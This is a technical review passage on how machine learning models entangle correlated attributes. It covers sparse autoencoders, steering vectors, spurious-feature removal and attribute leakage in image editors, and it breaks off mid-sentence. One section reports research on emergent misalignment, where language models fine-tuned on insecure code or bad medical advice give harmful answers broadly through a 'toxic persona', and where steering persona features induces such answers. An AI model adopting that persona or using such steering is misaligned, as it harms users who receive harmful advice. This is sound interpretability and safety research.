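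The requirement about combinations excludes the sum and the difference. Suppose that height and foot length each range from 0 to 1 and that every combination occurs. Plotted by height and foot length, the possible people fill a square. Plotted by sum and difference, they fill a diamond, where the difference must be zero when the sum is at its minimum or maximum. Only with height and foot length can each coordinate take all its values regardless of the other. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example with two bell curves, because unbounded bell curves have no such edges.

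To test this, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, generative models made of reversible steps, on artificial data with three, six or nine attributes. Flows with a penalty for effects not at right angles often recovered the attributes almost perfectly, and did about as well with correlated attributes as with independent ones. Flows without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the attributes. For the correlated data, the researchers let the flows learn the dependence between latent dimensions, so the fixed prior of Proposition 1 did not apply.

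The theorem is consistent with Träuble and colleagues' results. It requires every combination to be possible, and in their most strongly correlated data some combinations had a probability of practically zero. A bird dataset with no waterbirds on land would have the same problem. Where rare combinations exist, they mark the corners of the square, but a method that learns from a finite sample may need more than a few of them.

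Another approach requires that recombined latent vectors decode to valid images, instead of requiring independence. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports DCI scores of about 0.80 on Shapes3D with one to three correlated pairs of attributes, compared with 0.84 without correlation. The drop is smaller than the variation between training runs. But the paper gives only averages over all attributes, which can hide a pair that shares latent dimensions.

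### Mixing in larger models

Models without a prior mix correlated attributes too, if they have to compress. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text, using far fewer than 10,000 dimensions. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in the compressed space, and the model estimates its presence $f_i$ as

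$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $b_i$ is a constant. The sum is interference from other words. If the words were unrelated, it would be pure error. But "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so giving them similar directions lets the presence of one help to reconstruct the other.

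In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, related words formed clear clusters when the model had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when they penalised large weights. Giving every word its own direction of length 1 requires squared weights that add up to about 10,000, while projecting onto 200 principal components requires only 200. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle. Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, and Prieto and colleagues offer their results as an explanation, although their autoencoder is far simpler than a language model.

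People use sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures, but the autoencoders can also create new ones. A sparse autoencoder describes a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that it merges correlated features when it has fewer slots than there are features to represent. The paper tested this on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, by adding 64 slots to a trained sparse autoencoder and checking whether the old slots stopped representing parts of the features that the new slots learned. On Gemma, the effect shrank as the width increased from 128 slots to 65,536, but never reached zero.

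Allowing too few features to be active at once also leads a sparse autoencoder to mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and limited the autoencoder to 5 active at once. The trained autoencoder mixed correlated features and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct features. As with Proposition 1, the mixture scores better on the training objective. *Sparse but Wrong* also proves that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. When features are negatively correlated, each is mixed with the opposite of the other, so a feature for French poetry may contain a trace of "not Harry Potter".

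There is evidence that large image models are less likely to mix attributes when their training data contains more varied combinations of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on pairs of attributes and varied how many combinations the training data contained. Accuracy on new combinations improved with more varied combinations, but not with more images of the same ones. The networks learned spurious features when there were few combinations, and each attribute contributed a separate, additive part to the representation only when there were many. Once a representation has that structure, seeing each attribute value in two combinations is enough, in theory, to recognise all the other combinations.

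The researchers then tested DINO and CLIP, two families of image models pretrained on large datasets. Both recognised unseen combinations better than chance but far from perfectly, which suggests that they only partly have the additive structure. Dataset size alone is unlikely to supply the missing combinations. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple".

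## Which attributes cannot be removed through a single dimension, and why?

Deleting a single dimension can fail to remove an attribute because correlated training data can lead a model to mix attributes. But an attribute can be hard to remove even when the training data are balanced. Its signal may be spread across many coordinates, or it may have a shape that does not fit on a line. The task may also depend on the attribute, or the model may represent it in different directions for different examples.

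These problems look alike because deleting the most suspicious dimension either leaves the attribute in place or makes the model worse, but different remedies work for each.

| Problem | Example | Does a larger subspace help? | Does a new basis help? | Do new data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal scattered over many coordinates | Background in some image models | Yes, at the risk of deleting useful signal | Yes | Yes, for finding the basis |
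| Attribute needs several dimensions | Day of the week | Yes, it is necessary | Not on its own | No |
| Task depends on the attribute | Shared words between two sentences | No, it does more damage | No | Partly, if they contain rare combinations |
| No consistent direction | Some behaviours of chatbots | Possibly | Unclear | New prompts did not |

### Signals scattered over many coordinates

Suppose a water background adds the same small amount to each of 100 coordinates. Each coordinate holds 1% of the background signal's variance, so deleting any one of them leaves 99%. Together, the 100 shifts form a single direction, but none of the axes lies along it. If the axes were rotated so that one did, deleting that one coordinate would remove the whole signal.

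*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the existing axes of three image models line up with the background in Waterbirds. ResNet-50 and RegNetY were trained with image labels, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output vector to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

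They then gave every neuron (here, one coordinate of that vector) a score. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributes to a neuron's value. With $a_i$ for the contributions to neuron $i$, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, the score for an image $x$ is

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\sum m \odot |a_i|}{\sum m} - \frac{\sum (1-m)\odot |a_i|}{\sum (1-m)}$$

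where the sums run over pixels. This is the average contribution of a bird pixel minus that of a background pixel. The researchers averaged the score over the training images, so a low value marks a neuron that responds mostly to the background. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, discarded the rest and trained a new classifier.

Keeping 100 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, and keeping any number up to 260 gave some improvement. The method also helped on RegNetY, but it produced worse results on DINOv2. DINOv2's neuron scores also varied less than ResNet-50's, and Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that its individual neurons most likely represent neither the background alone nor the bird alone.

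A random rotation of the vectors tested this interpretation. Rotation loses no information, and a linear classifier that uses all the coordinates can adjust its weights to compensate. But if a few of the original neurons specialise in the background, rotation mixes them with all the others, so selecting coordinates should stop working. It did stop working on ResNet-50 and RegNetY. On DINOv2 the rotation made much less difference, which is consistent with the model having no specialised neurons.

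Using principal component analysis to look for better axes lowered worst-group accuracy. A classifier trained on the first 20 components of ResNet-50's vectors reached only 51.3%, compared with 60.2% for standard training. The components with the most variance usually contained background information.

What worked was a basis learned with the help of labels. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder that splits the vector $z$ into a part $z_y$ for the bird, a part $z_c$ for the background and a part $z_n$ for everything else. Its loss is

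$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bird}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{background}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dependence}}$$

The first two terms (cross-entropies) are low when $z_y$ predicts the bird and $z_c$ predicts the background. The third term penalizes errors in reconstructing the original vector from all three parts. The last term measures the statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part, so minimizing it pushes them towards independence. Bird and background are correlated in the raw training set, so independence would be the wrong goal there. The researchers therefore repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common.

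| What the classifier received (ResNet-50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| First 20 principal components | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 neurons with the highest scores | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| 300 highest-scoring coordinates after a random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| First 20 principal components of the bird part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
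| All neurons, with balanced training images | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The best result, 81.7%, is about as good as training on images in which the background doesn't predict the bird. PCA helped this time because the autoencoder had already reduced the background information in the bird part, so most of the variance there came from the birds. The bird part also did better than neuron selection on DINOv2, so the background was separable there as well, but not along the model's own axes.

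These gains come partly from the new basis and partly from giving the autoencoder a background label for every image and a rebalanced training set. It is unclear why re-encoding ResNet-50's vectors without dropping any part raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points, since a reversible linear change should make no difference to a linear classifier. Darbinyan and colleagues suspect that the encoder happened to lose some of the background information.

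Anyone with background labels can test for scattering before deleting anything, by training one classifier to predict the background from all the coordinates and another to predict it from the single best coordinate. If the first does well and the second does badly, the signal is scattered, and deleting one coordinate will not remove it. The rotation test is a similar check for a ranking of neurons. If the ranking works no better on the original axes than on random ones, the axes have no special meaning.

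### Circles and unordered categories

Changing the basis is not enough when the attribute itself needs more than one dimension. Hue is an example, because the colours run in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If a single latent dimension represented hue without sudden jumps, its value would have to rise from its minimum to its maximum and come back down over one trip round the colour wheel. At least two different hues would then share every value in between. Giving each hue its own value requires cutting the circle somewhere, for example at red, which puts two nearly identical reds at opposite ends of the line.

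Two dimensions solve the problem. The days of the week, numbered $\alpha = 0$ for Monday to 6 for Sunday, fit on a circle with the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\; \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

Deleting the sine leaves the cosine, which is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Someone given only this number could still name the right day 57% of the time, compared with 14% for a blind guess. Rotating the axes first does not help. Every direction in the plane holds exactly half of the variance, and the remaining axis gives each day a different value unless it passes through one of the seven days.

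Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions, and in both models they found groups where the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

To separate real multi-dimensional features from bundles of simpler ones, the researchers call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and separate dimensions for each breed of dog would never be active together. A circle fails both conditions. Knowing the cosine narrows the sine down to two values, so the parts are dependent, and most days need both coordinates at once. Real activations never meet these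 definitions exactly, so the researchers scored how reducible each group of features was. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th as candidates for irreducible features.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. For this task, the plane therefore carries nearly all the information about the day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle does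 not prove that the model uses it.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but measured it at no more than 6.3 degrees, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

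Seven separate points on a circle still need two dimensions, so this correction does not make the weekday any easier to delete. It does suggest that deleting the plane would do little harm to the time of day, since 99.8% of that variation lies outside the plane. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation round the circle at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Editing the weekday by moving round the circle therefore makes the output jump from day to day, with no meaningful values in between.

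Unordered categories cause a similar difficulty. If a dataset has forests, lakes and deserts as backgrounds, and each differs equally from the other two, their averages form a triangle. Deleting the direction from forest to lake makes those two indistinguishable but leaves both different from desert. In general, $k$ equally different categories need $k-1$ dimensions. Deleting one direction can remove a single distinction, such as "desert or not", but not background type altogether.

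If labels exist, one can find the minimum size of the subspace that must be removed to delete an attribute by calculating the average activation for each category, subtracting the overall average, and counting the directions along which the results vary. If the categories form an ideal circle, there are two such directions, with equal variance. More photographs or sentences would give a better estimate of these directions but wouldn't reduce their number.

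### Attributes that the task needs

A model may need an attribute for its task even if it can also use that attribute as a spurious shortcut. In natural language inference, for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and the two sentences share most of their words. In common training sets, such overlap is correlated with the answer "follows", so a model can learn to give that answer whenever the words match. This answer is wrong for "The doctor paid the actor", whose words also all appear in "The doctor was paid by the actor" but which does not follow from it. Yet a model with no information about which words match could not do the task at all.

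Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, capture the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a feature $X$ with value $x$ and a correct label $Y$ with value $y$, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y_{X \neq x} \neq y \mid X = x,\, Y = y\big), \qquad \text{PS} = P\big(Y_{X = x} = y \mid X \neq x,\, Y \neq y\big)$$

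$Y_{X\neq x}$ is the label that the example would have if someone replaced only the feature. PN is therefore the chance that removing the feature changes the correct label, and PS is the chance that adding it produces the label. The director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS, because changing the name does not turn praise into criticism. The word "not" has a high PN, because removing it often reverses the meaning, but a low PS, because a sentence with "not" can still be positive. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a low PS spurious. They call a spurious feature irrelevant if its PN is also low and necessary if its PN is high.

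They compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in RoBERTa-large, a language model they trained on natural language inference. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added to some sentences, and the necessary one was the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In both cases they balanced the training data so that the feature did not predict the label. They then removed the feature from the model's representation by repeated projection, which means training a linear classifier to detect the feature, deleting the direction the classifier uses, and repeating the process.

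Removing the exclamation marks made no significant difference to task accuracy. Word overlap became hard to detect only after around 300 rounds of projection, and at that point task accuracy also fell sharply. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy on the most affected groups of examples, such as sentence pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The result fits their theory, but each projection may also have removed other information, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of losing a necessary feature from the damage done by so many projections.

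An artificial task in the same paper illustrates the logic. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols. The label is 1 if exactly one of two statements is true: the first two symbols are identical, or the symbol "2" occurs in the sequence. If each statement is true in half of the sequences, independently of the other, a test for association would find no connection between the presence of "2" and the label. But a classifier that cannot detect the "2" can do no better than chance, even if it always detects whether the first two symbols are identical. Joshi and colleagues trained networks on this task and found that the presence of "2" remained easy to read from their representations whether or not it correlated with the label. In a version where the "2" was irrelevant, its presence became harder to read as the correlation weakened.

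This explains a puzzling result on real sentences. Compression measures how easily a feature can be read from a representation by how much the representation shortens a description of that feature. Balancing the data by discarding examples lowered compression from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks but barely changed it for word overlap, which went from 3.5 to 3.6. A leftover trace of an attribute therefore doesn't prove that debiasing has failed, since the model may be using the attribute properly. The contrast depends on the method, because two other debiasing methods left the exclamation marks almost as easy to read as before.

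Deleting word overlap would hurt performance even if it had a dimension of its own, so the obstacle in such cases is not geometric. A larger subspace or a better basis would only make the deletion more thorough. Balanced data help somewhat, but when Joshi and colleagues trained the model only on balanced examples with high overlap, it still did poorly on examples with low overlap, because the two groups require different knowledge. They conclude that the model needs more examples of the rare constructions to learn how the feature combines with the rest of the sentence.

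Researchers can check beforehand whether an attribute is necessary by changing it in a sample of examples and asking a person whether the correct answer changes. A language model can propose the replacements, but people have to supply the labels. In Waterbirds, the background is clearly unnecessary, since a gull is still a gull on any background. For text, the answer is often unclear, and Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the spurious features researchers study in language are necessary.

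### Behaviours without a consistent direction

In the cases so far, the attribute had a fixed location, even if it spanned several dimensions. But for some behaviours of language models, different examples correspond to different directions. The evidence comes from steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to strengthen a behaviour or subtract to weaken it.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Each behaviour has its own set of multiple-choice questions. One question, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. The model reads each question $x_i$ twice, once followed by the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_i^+$, and once by the other answer, $y_i^-$. The steering vector $\mathbf{s}$ is the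 average difference between the resulting activations $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^+) - \mathbf{a}(x_i, y_i^-)$$

Braun calculated each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average, adding the vector made the matching answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

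Two properties of the activations predicted which behaviours would respond. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences $\Delta_i$ and their mean $\mathbf{s}$. The second is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^+ - \text{mean}^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^+ + \text{var}^-)}}$$

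Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours with high agreement and a high $d'$. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two patterns.

The lengths of the vectors indicate how weakly the differences agree. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel in the average, so $\mathbf{s}$ is shorter than a typical $\Delta_i$. The individual differences were about twice as long as $\mathbf{s}$ for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with $\mathbf{s}$ would be exactly one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest. Deleting a direction from a vector removes a fraction of its squared length equal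 to the squared cosine between them. For an example with a cosine of 0.25, this would remove about 6% and leave 94%.

Those percentages overstate the problem because the differences include more than the behaviour. The two versions of a question also end in different letters, such as "A" and "B", and the letter that matches the behaviour varies between questions. Averaging therefore cancels the difference between the letters, as it should.

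Braun tried seven kinds of prompt to see whether better examples would produce a better vector. Some prompts gave explicit instructions to show the behaviour, and some included five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt was clearly better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were mostly hard to steer with the rest. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour.

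The same experiment also weakens the case that directional agreement causes reliable steering. When prompts included instructions or worked examples, the individual differences pointed in much more similar directions, perhaps because every pair then differed by the same added text, but steering did not become more reliable. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but misleading as a target to improve.

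It is also unclear whether a better direction would help. For the behaviours that resisted steering, the two kinds of activation overlapped along the steering direction. Braun found a direction that separated them completely by using linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling two groups apart. But the calculation used 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and when there are more coordinates than points, some direction will almost always separate any two groups, even random ones.

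Braun attributes the failures to the method's simplicity, since it adds the same vector to every activation whatever the context. A method that used several directions, or chose one according to the context, might do better, but Braun does not test this. A few dozen pairs of examples are enough to warn that a behaviour may be hard to steer. For the behaviours that were easy to steer, a vector from a small sample already pointed almost the same way as one from 500 pairs, while for the others the vector's direction took more pairs to stabilise.

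### When one direction is enough

A single direction does sometimes control a complex attribute. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on narrow but harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A common explanation is that the training material strengthens a persona, a type of speaker that the model could already imitate. The persona is a spurious attribute because writing code or talking about medicine does not require it.

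In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the internals of OpenAI's models before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned personas, of which a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available models. Steering individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to its original level.

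Measurements of the weights also support this. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* examines how training changed 196 weight matrices of a small model. Singular value decomposition splits each change into separate patterns, ordered by strength $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. After training on bad medical advice, the first pattern accounted for 60.2% of the variance on average and was 2.3 times as strong as the second. After training on financial advice with a right-wing slant, the figures were 63.4% and 2.8. Each of the remaining patterns was 1.1 to 1.4 times as strong as the next.

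According to the paper, every training example carries the same persona, so the persona's changes add up in one direction. The task consists of many different skills, so its changes point in different directions. Unlike the persona examples, the examples of Braun's hard-to-change behaviours also point in different directions, which makes their average smaller.

The strengths also offer a way to estimate in advance how many directions an attribute needs. One calculates the gaps

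$$G_j = \log \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_{j+1}}$$

and takes the $j$ with the largest gap. For the medical advice, a ratio of 2.3 gives $G_1 = 0.83$, while the later gaps lie between 0.10 and 0.34, so the answer is one. The paper recommends trusting a gap only if it recurs across many matrices and training runs. If there is no clear gap, the assumption of a few dominant directions does not hold. A gap does not identify the attribute, however. What supports the reading as a persona is that a training method which blocks the first pattern greatly reduced the misaligned answers and preserved most of the task.

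"One direction" also needs qualification. The analysis finds one pattern per matrix, or 196 across the model, and about 40% of the variance lies outside them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses four directions per subject area. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same text twice, once after a description of its author as reckless and once after a description of its author as cautious, and kept the four strongest directions of difference. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001. This shows that the persona's representation is not confined to a single subject. It doesn't show that one direction would have been too few, because Nadaf fixed the number at four.

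Deleting this subspace from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the training data were meant to teach. The persona was apparently necessary for that behaviour, much as word overlap is for inference, so it was not safe to remove even though it occupied a compact subspace. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, but none removed the misalignment. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the persona's signal re-formed in the subspace the edit had cleared.

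## What else changes when an entangled attribute is edited in a generated image?

Editing a generated face to look older may also add glasses or make a woman's face look male. In the generator's training photographs, older people wear glasses more often and are more often men, and the generator has learned to produce these attributes together. How this side effect arises and how to address it depend on the type of generator.

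### Moving along a direction in a GAN

In a GAN, an edit is a step through the latent space. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN for finding the direction of that step. They generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they selected the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of latent vectors. The attribute's direction is the boundary's normal vector $\mathbf{n}$, scaled to length 1. The edit is then

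$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{edit}} = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{n}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. (The traversals that researchers use to detect biases work the same way.)

In a GAN trained on a high-resolution version of CelebA, the latent directions for several attributes overlapped. The cosine was 0.49 between "older" and "male", 0.38 between "older" and "eyeglasses", and 0.52 between "male" and "eyeglasses". The directions for pose and smile were almost at right angles to all the others. In the generated faces, the attributes had similar correlations for the same three pairs, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. A step of length 1 towards "older" therefore also moves the face 0.49 towards "male", and making some of the women older also turned them into men.

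The remedy, conditional manipulation, subtracts one direction from the other:

$$\mathbf{n}_1' = \mathbf{n}_1 - (\mathbf{n}_1^\top\mathbf{n}_2)\,\mathbf{n}_2$$

If $\mathbf{n}_1$ is age and $\mathbf{n}_2$ is gender, the new direction is at a right angle to gender, so moving along it ages the face without crossing the gender boundary. This worked well in Shen and colleagues' examples, and they could also hold several attributes fixed at once, such as age and gender when adding glasses.

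Subtraction stops working when the two directions nearly coincide, because very little is left. If their cosine is $c$, the remainder has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At $c = 0.49$ this is 0.87, and a step only 15% longer produces the original amount of ageing. At $c = 0.99$ it is 0.14, and the step must be seven times as long. Long steps distort the picture, and faces far from the boundary no longer looked like the same person. Small errors in the two estimated directions also matter more, since they can make up much of a short remainder. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work, that projection can hardly separate two attributes that share a subspace, but they expect this to be rare in a space with many dimensions. As with height and foot length, changing one attribute alone leads to combinations that the training data barely cover.

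The method can also fail when the directions are at right angles. StyleGAN, the second GAN in these experiments, converts the random vector into another vector before drawing the image. In this second space, almost all the directions were at right angles and edits had fewer side effects overall, but age edits still added glasses. The glasses had become part of the age direction itself, so there was nothing to subtract. On average, an age edit raised the classifier's score for age by 0.54, for glasses by 0.20, and for gender by only 0.03.

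A small cosine is therefore weak evidence that an edit will change only one attribute. Scoring the edited images is a better test. It can also show that editing one attribute affects a second more than editing the second affects the first, which a cosine can't show because it is the same in both orders. In the first GAN, ageing a face had little effect on glasses, but adding glasses made the face look much older. Ageing may have had little effect because this GAN rarely generated glasses, so a small shift towards them seldom made a pair appear.

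### Changing a code or a condition in a diffusion model

A diffusion autoencoder represents an image as a semantic code, which holds high-level content such as age and expression, and a noise map, which holds the remaining detail. An encoder computes the code, and running the denoising process in reverse then produces the noise map. To edit the image, one changes the code, keeps the noise map and runs the denoising process forwards.

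The code can be as entangled as a GAN's latent vector. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) searched for changes to the code that would alter a network's estimate of a person's age. The resulting faces looked realistic, but their shape, skin colour, teeth and accessories changed as well. A related method edited the pixels instead. It mainly altered the texture of the face, so more of the picture stayed intact, but the change in age was less convincing.

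A conditional diffusion model receives the attributes as a separate input $\mathbf{c}$. At each step $t$, its network predicts the noise in the current image $\mathbf{x}_t$. The image often follows the attributes too loosely, so most systems strengthen their influence with classifier-free guidance. During training, developers randomly replace $\mathbf{c}$ with an empty value $\varnothing$, which teaches the network to predict the noise with and without the attributes. When generating an image, the system combines the prediction with attributes, $\epsilon_{\mathbf{c}}$, and the one without, $\epsilon_\varnothing$:

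$$\epsilon_{\text{CFG}} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\mathbf{c}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With a guidance weight $\omega$ of 1, this is the ordinary prediction with attributes. A larger weight exaggerates the difference the attributes make, which corresponds to sampling from a distribution proportional to $p(\mathbf{x}_t)\,p(\mathbf{c}|\mathbf{x}_t)^\omega$. This distribution favours images that show the attributes clearly. For example, if one face is "male" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the second factor favours the first face by 1.5 to 1 at $\omega = 1$ and by 3.4 to 1 at $\omega = 3$.

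Editing a photograph means recovering its noise map, changing one attribute in $\mathbf{c}$ and generating the image again with guidance. But $\mathbf{c}$ also contains the attributes that should stay the same, and guidance with a single weight exaggerates those too. *Decoupled Classifier-Free Guidance for Counterfactual Diffusion Models* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2025) shows a face edited to smile. With strong guidance, the face also looked older, acquired glasses and no longer resembled the same person.

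### Attribute amplification in chest X-rays

Members of the same team had already found this problem in another type of generator, a VAE with several layers of latent variables. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) used this VAE to edit race, sex and pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. They named the problem attribute amplification, meaning that an edit exaggerates attributes it should leave alone.

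They trained classifiers on real X-rays and tested them on edited ones. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it (50% is chance). Changing a patient's sex should not affect the disease, so the disease classifier should do equally well on real and edited images. If it does better on the edited ones, the edit has made sick patients look sicker or healthy ones healthier.

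| Edited attribute | Fine-tuning | AUC for race | AUC for sex | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real images) | – | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | None | 68.9 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | Hard labels | 99.0 | 99.7 | 96.4 |
| Race | Soft labels | 98.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Sex | None | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex | Hard labels | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex | Soft labels | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| Disease | None | 93.7 | 99.2 | 70.6 |
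| Disease | Hard labels | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Disease | Soft labels | 93.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |

Without fine-tuning, the edits were too weak. For example, the race classifier's AUC was only 68.9% after an edit to race. Earlier researchers had solved this by fine-tuning the generator until a fixed classifier assigned the intended hard (yes-or-no) labels to the edited images. This made the edits effective but also amplified the other attributes. Editing sex raised the AUC for disease from 94.2% to 97.8%.

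This happens because a hard label can't represent how pronounced a disease is. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the classifier gives the real X-ray a disease probability of 0.65. The hard label is 1. If $q$ is the classifier's probability for the edited image, the usual penalty is $-\log q$, which is 0.43 at $q = 0.65$ and keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. Fine-tuning on an edit of race therefore also rewards the generator for drawing a more obvious effusion.

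A soft label replaces the 1 with 0.65, the classifier's output for the original image. The penalty becomes $-0.65\log q - 0.35\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.65$, so making the effusion more or less visible now increases the penalty. Xia and colleagues kept hard labels for the edited attribute and any attribute it causes. With soft labels for the rest, the rise in the disease AUC after an edit of sex shrank from 3.6 points to 0.3, and the rise in the race AUC after an edit of disease disappeared, but the edited attribute itself remained exaggerated.

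They also trained new classifiers only on edited images, which developers use as extra training data, and tested them on real images. When sex was the edited attribute, the disease classifier reached 89.8% after hard-label fine-tuning and 94.0% after soft-label fine-tuning, close to the 94.2% of a classifier trained on real images. The sex classifier fell further short, reaching 90.0% with soft labels compared with 99.6% for real images. When race was edited, soft labels did not improve the race classifier over hard labels.

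Soft labels keep the classifier's output steady, but they do not necessarily preserve the attribute. If the disease classifier relied partly on a hospital's tag, the fine-tuned generator could keep that output steady by leaving the tag in place while still altering the lungs.

### Separate weights for changed and unchanged attributes

A diffusion model can amplify attributes without any such fine-tuning, because the guidance weight alone is enough. Xia and colleagues' 2025 method, decoupled guidance, therefore divides the attributes into two groups. The affected group contains the edited attribute and everything it causes, and the invariant group contains the rest. Each group has its own weight:

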